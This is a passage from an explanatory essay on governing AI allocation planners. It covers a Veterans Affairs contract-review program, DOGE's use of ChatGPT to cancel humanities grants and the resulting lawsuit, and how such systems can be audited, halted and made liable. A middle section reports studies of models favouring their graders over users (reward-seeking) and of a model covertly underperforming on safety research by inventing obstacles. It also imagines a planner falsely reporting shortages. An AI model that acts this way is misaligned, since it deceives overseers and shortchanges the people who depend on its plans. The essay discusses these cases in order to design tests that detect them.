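ProPublica found from the code and prompts of Lavingia's program that it instructed a language model to mark for cancellation anything that was not "directly supporting patient care". That phrase was in effect the objective, and applying it required more knowledge of hospitals than Lavingia or the model had. The program passed on only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, and the model valued more than 1,000 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth about $35,000.

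GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that the program flagged more than 2,000 contracts and that the department cancelled about 600 in all, without disclosing what part AI had played. Those totals do not show how many of the 600 the program had flagged. Members of Congress questioned the department's use of AI, and a lawyer at a watchdog group told ProPublica that the department's "stonewalling" left him with no confidence that anyone had checked the cancelled contracts properly.

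A lawsuit over humanities grants produced a much fuller record. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities cancelled about 1,400 grants, worth more than $100 million according to the Free Speech Center. DOGE staff had pasted short descriptions of grants into ChatGPT and asked it to say, in under 120 characters, whether each related to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The cancellation letters carried the name of the endowment's acting chair, Michael McDonald.

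Scholars and their associations sued. The government first produced fewer than 30 documents to explain all the cancellations. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that Judge Colleen McMahon ruled in December 2025 that this could not be the whole record. She ordered the government to hand over more records, including the shared spreadsheet officials had used for the review. The government produced about 3,700 documents the next month and tried unsuccessfully to withhold another 96. One of the plaintiffs, ACLS, has since published spreadsheets that rate the grants' "DEI involvement" as high, medium, low or not applicable.

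On 7 May 2026 McMahon ruled that the cancellations violated the constitutional rights to free speech and equal protection. PBS quotes her calling them "a textbook example of unconstitutional viewpoint discrimination". She also held that DOGE had no authority from Congress to cancel grants, so McDonald's name on the letters did not make the cancellations lawful. The government appealed in July, and the case was still open in late August.

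McMahon did not need to know how ChatGPT works, because the documents showed what officials were looking for and who had chosen the grants. But the plaintiffs waited about eight months for most of those documents. The central one was a spreadsheet that several people could edit, and the evidence also included text messages from an official's personal phone. A law on AI planners should require agencies to keep such records from the start, in a form nobody can alter.

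### Audit and liability

With a reliable log and a saved copy of the system, an auditor can rerun past decisions. If she reruns 300 chosen at random and every result matches the log, she can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one decision in 100 would fail to match. She has to draw the sample herself. She should also answer to the legislature, since an auditor hired by the agency may lose her next contract if she finds fault with it.

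Rerunning decisions would have caught little at Veterans Affairs, because much of the trouble came from the instructions. An auditor there would also have needed someone who knew hospital contracts to judge a sample without seeing the program's answers.

Liability does little to prevent mistakes if few people claim compensation. Suppose each wrongful refusal does 10,000 worth of harm and one wronged applicant in 20 wins full compensation. The agency then pays an average of 500 per mistake. A check that cost 1,000 for each mistake it prevented would be worth having, but the agency would save money by leaving it out. Making the agency compensate everyone whose case an audit finds was wrongly decided would bring what it pays closer to the harm it does.

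The agency should pay first and then recover the money from the supplier or developer if the saved versions show that either was at fault. An applicant has no contract with either and cannot easily work out which to sue. The EU's new product liability rules, which apply to software sold from 9 December 2026, would seldom help her because they cover injury, damaged property and lost data, not the loss of a flat or a grant. Suppliers will charge more if they have to carry this risk, and small ones may stop bidding.

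### Halting the planner while goods keep moving

People will hesitate to halt a planner if that would leave shops and hospitals without supplies, so the planner needs a fallback. The simplest is to repeat the last approved plan, which in the two-good economy was 40 A and 20 B. Suppose the agency halts the AI, and a breakdown then cuts the available machine-hours from 100 to 90. The old plan now requires too many machine-hours, but a clerk can reduce both goods by a tenth, to 36 A and 18 B. With both goods weighted equally, this plan is worth 54. A working planner would have produced a plan of 33⅓ A and 23⅓ B, worth 56⅔, so the clerk's plan loses less than 5 per cent of the value.

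The loss would grow as conditions moved further from those of the last plan. Stocks give the agency more time. For example, a clinic with three weeks' supply of a drug can get through a two-week halt. Staff also need regular practice at running the fallback.

The humanities case had only a partial fallback. In July 2025 McMahon suspended the cancellations and barred the endowment from giving the money to anyone else, which kept a remedy possible. But she believed that only another court could order the payments, so the scholars still went without the money. Congress could have required in advance that approved grants continue until a court decides.

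An auditor or a court should be able to halt the system, as well as the agency, because the agency may be slow to admit a fault. But people who do better under the fallback will have a reason to demand halts. In the housing example, the longest-waiting applicants would gain from any halt that brought back today's rule. If a halt lapsed after ten days unless a judge renewed it, those applicants could not use it to block a change permanently.

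### Why an AI may pursue something else

A linear programming solver optimizes the formula it is given. A learned model may instead pursue the approval of its grader, the person or program that scores its outputs during training, much as Soviet managers pursued their targets. As long as the grader rewards exactly what the law requires, a model that seeks approval behaves the same as one that aims to do what the law requires, and nobody can tell them apart.

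In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a study by the safety lab Apollo Research and OpenAI, Højmark and colleagues tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions sided more with the grader. Because the evidence comes from a single run of an older model, it can't show how common this tendency is in the systems agencies buy, but it gives reason to doubt that more training of the same kind will remove it.

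In a housing agency, the graders might be inspectors who read the program's written reasons but never visit a tenant. A model trained to get high grades from them could write convincing reasons for poor allocations.

A model may also underperform without reporting it. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model had abandoned working solutions and invented obstacles in some safety research. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16 per cent when described as research to make AI more capable. An earlier model had shown essentially no gap. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work and grew during training. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, and its monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

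OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of these tasks. A planner's supervisors could also deal with an open refusal much more easily. Suppose a model with doubts about animal farming has to schedule feed deliveries. If it refuses, the minister can give the job to someone else and defend the policy in public. But if it falsely reports that no more trucks are available, farmers get less feed than the law intended and everyone blames a truck shortage. Nobody has shown that a model would do this in an allocation system, but a government that used such a system would need to test for it.

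### Tests for an allocator

OpenAI's comparison would be easy to adapt. Testers could give the planner the same delivery problem many times, describing the customer as a school in half the cases and a slaughterhouse in the other half, and compare the quality of the plans. They would need about 490 independent cases under each description to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 10 and 16 per cent.

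If the plan is a linear programme, an auditor can also check it without trusting the AI, by asking for the shadow prices. With equal weights on the two goods, the plan of 40 A and 20 B is worth 60. At shadow prices of one third per hour and one third per tonne, the 100 hours and 80 tonnes available are also worth 60. At these prices, neither good is worth more than the resources it takes, so no plan can be worth more than 60, and this one must be the best. If the AI had offered 38 A and 20 B, the plan would have been worth 58, and the auditor would have seen that this was 2 less than the value of the resources.

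This proof takes the constraints as given. If the AI reports 70 tonnes of material when there are 80, the best plan under the false limit is 43⅓ A and 13⅓ B. The plan and the reported resources again have equal values, 56⅔ each, but the south has lost a third of its supply. Someone has to count the material in the warehouse to catch this.

Testers could check for grader-pleasing by varying what the system is told about its inspectors. Half the invented cases could include a note saying that inspectors will look only at waiting times this month. The allocations should stay the same, because the note doesn't change the law. Testers could go further and use Højmark and colleagues' method to teach a copy of the system that the inspectors and the legislature want different things. The system might behave better if it recognised a test, so some cases should be real ones from the log with the names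 changed.

### Why people would try to capture the objective

Suppose an economy produces 1,000 billion a year in 100 markets of equal size. A cartel that raises prices by 10 per cent in one of them takes an extra 1 billion at most. Someone who skews a single plan for the whole economy so that 1 per cent of output goes to his own firms gets 10 billion, so he can afford to spend far more on lobbying or bribes than the cartel.

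He may also need only a small change. In the two-good economy, moving the weights from 1.9:1 to 2.1:1 takes the south from 20 B to none. He could leave the published weights alone and alter the data or a software update, where Parson expected insiders to apply quiet pressure. The humanities grants show how much a few people at the centre can do. Many separate expert panels had recommended the grants, and a small team cancelled them using one question and a spreadsheet.

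However, one objective is easier to watch than 100 markets. Journalists and rival parties could concentrate on it, and an open change to its weights would alert everyone who stood to lose. This is an advantage where the press and courts are free and the records are public, but it helps little against a hidden change that nobody outside the agency can test for.

### Separate roles, rival systems and limits on scope

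One defence is to split the work, so that the legislature sets the weights, the agency runs the system, another office keeps the logs and an outside auditor tests it. If the agency and the auditor each had an independent one-in-ten chance of being corrupt, the chance that both were corrupt would be one in 100. If the same minister appoints both, that chance may be close to one in ten. Separation also slows urgent repairs and lets each office blame the others, so the law should still name one body that must answer complaints first.

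Another defence is to have several systems draw up the plan and make officials explain any large difference. Two systems that each miss 10% of faults would both miss only 1% if their mistakes were unrelated. If half of each system's misses came from a model they share, they would both miss at least 5%. To reduce shared mistakes, governments would have to pay for different developers and data, and for the extra computing. 24 Orë's *Prokurimet publike me asistent të ri virtual* reports that a second assistant, Gjoni, will join Diella in Albania's new procurement system. Gjoni could serve as a check on Diella only if it were built and run by someone other than Diella's developer and operator.

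Limiting each planner to one good or one region reduces what anyone can gain by capturing it, but it can waste resources. Suppose the two-good economy has one planner for A and another for B, each with 50 machine-hours and 40 tonnes of material. A's planner can make 25 A before its hours run out, and B's planner can make 20 B before its material runs out. Together they make 45 units instead of 60. But B's planner has 30 hours left over, and if it can pass them to A's planner, output of A rises to 40 and the total returns to 60. In a real economy, one planner's surplus would seldom match another's shortage so exactly, and the planners would need a price or a rule for such exchanges, which someone could also try to manipulate.

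Limiting a planner's scope is the best defence to start with, because it restricts the damage even if the auditors are corrupt and every test misses the fault. A government could widen the scope later, once outsiders had audited the planner for several years and staff had halted it at least once without interrupting supplies.
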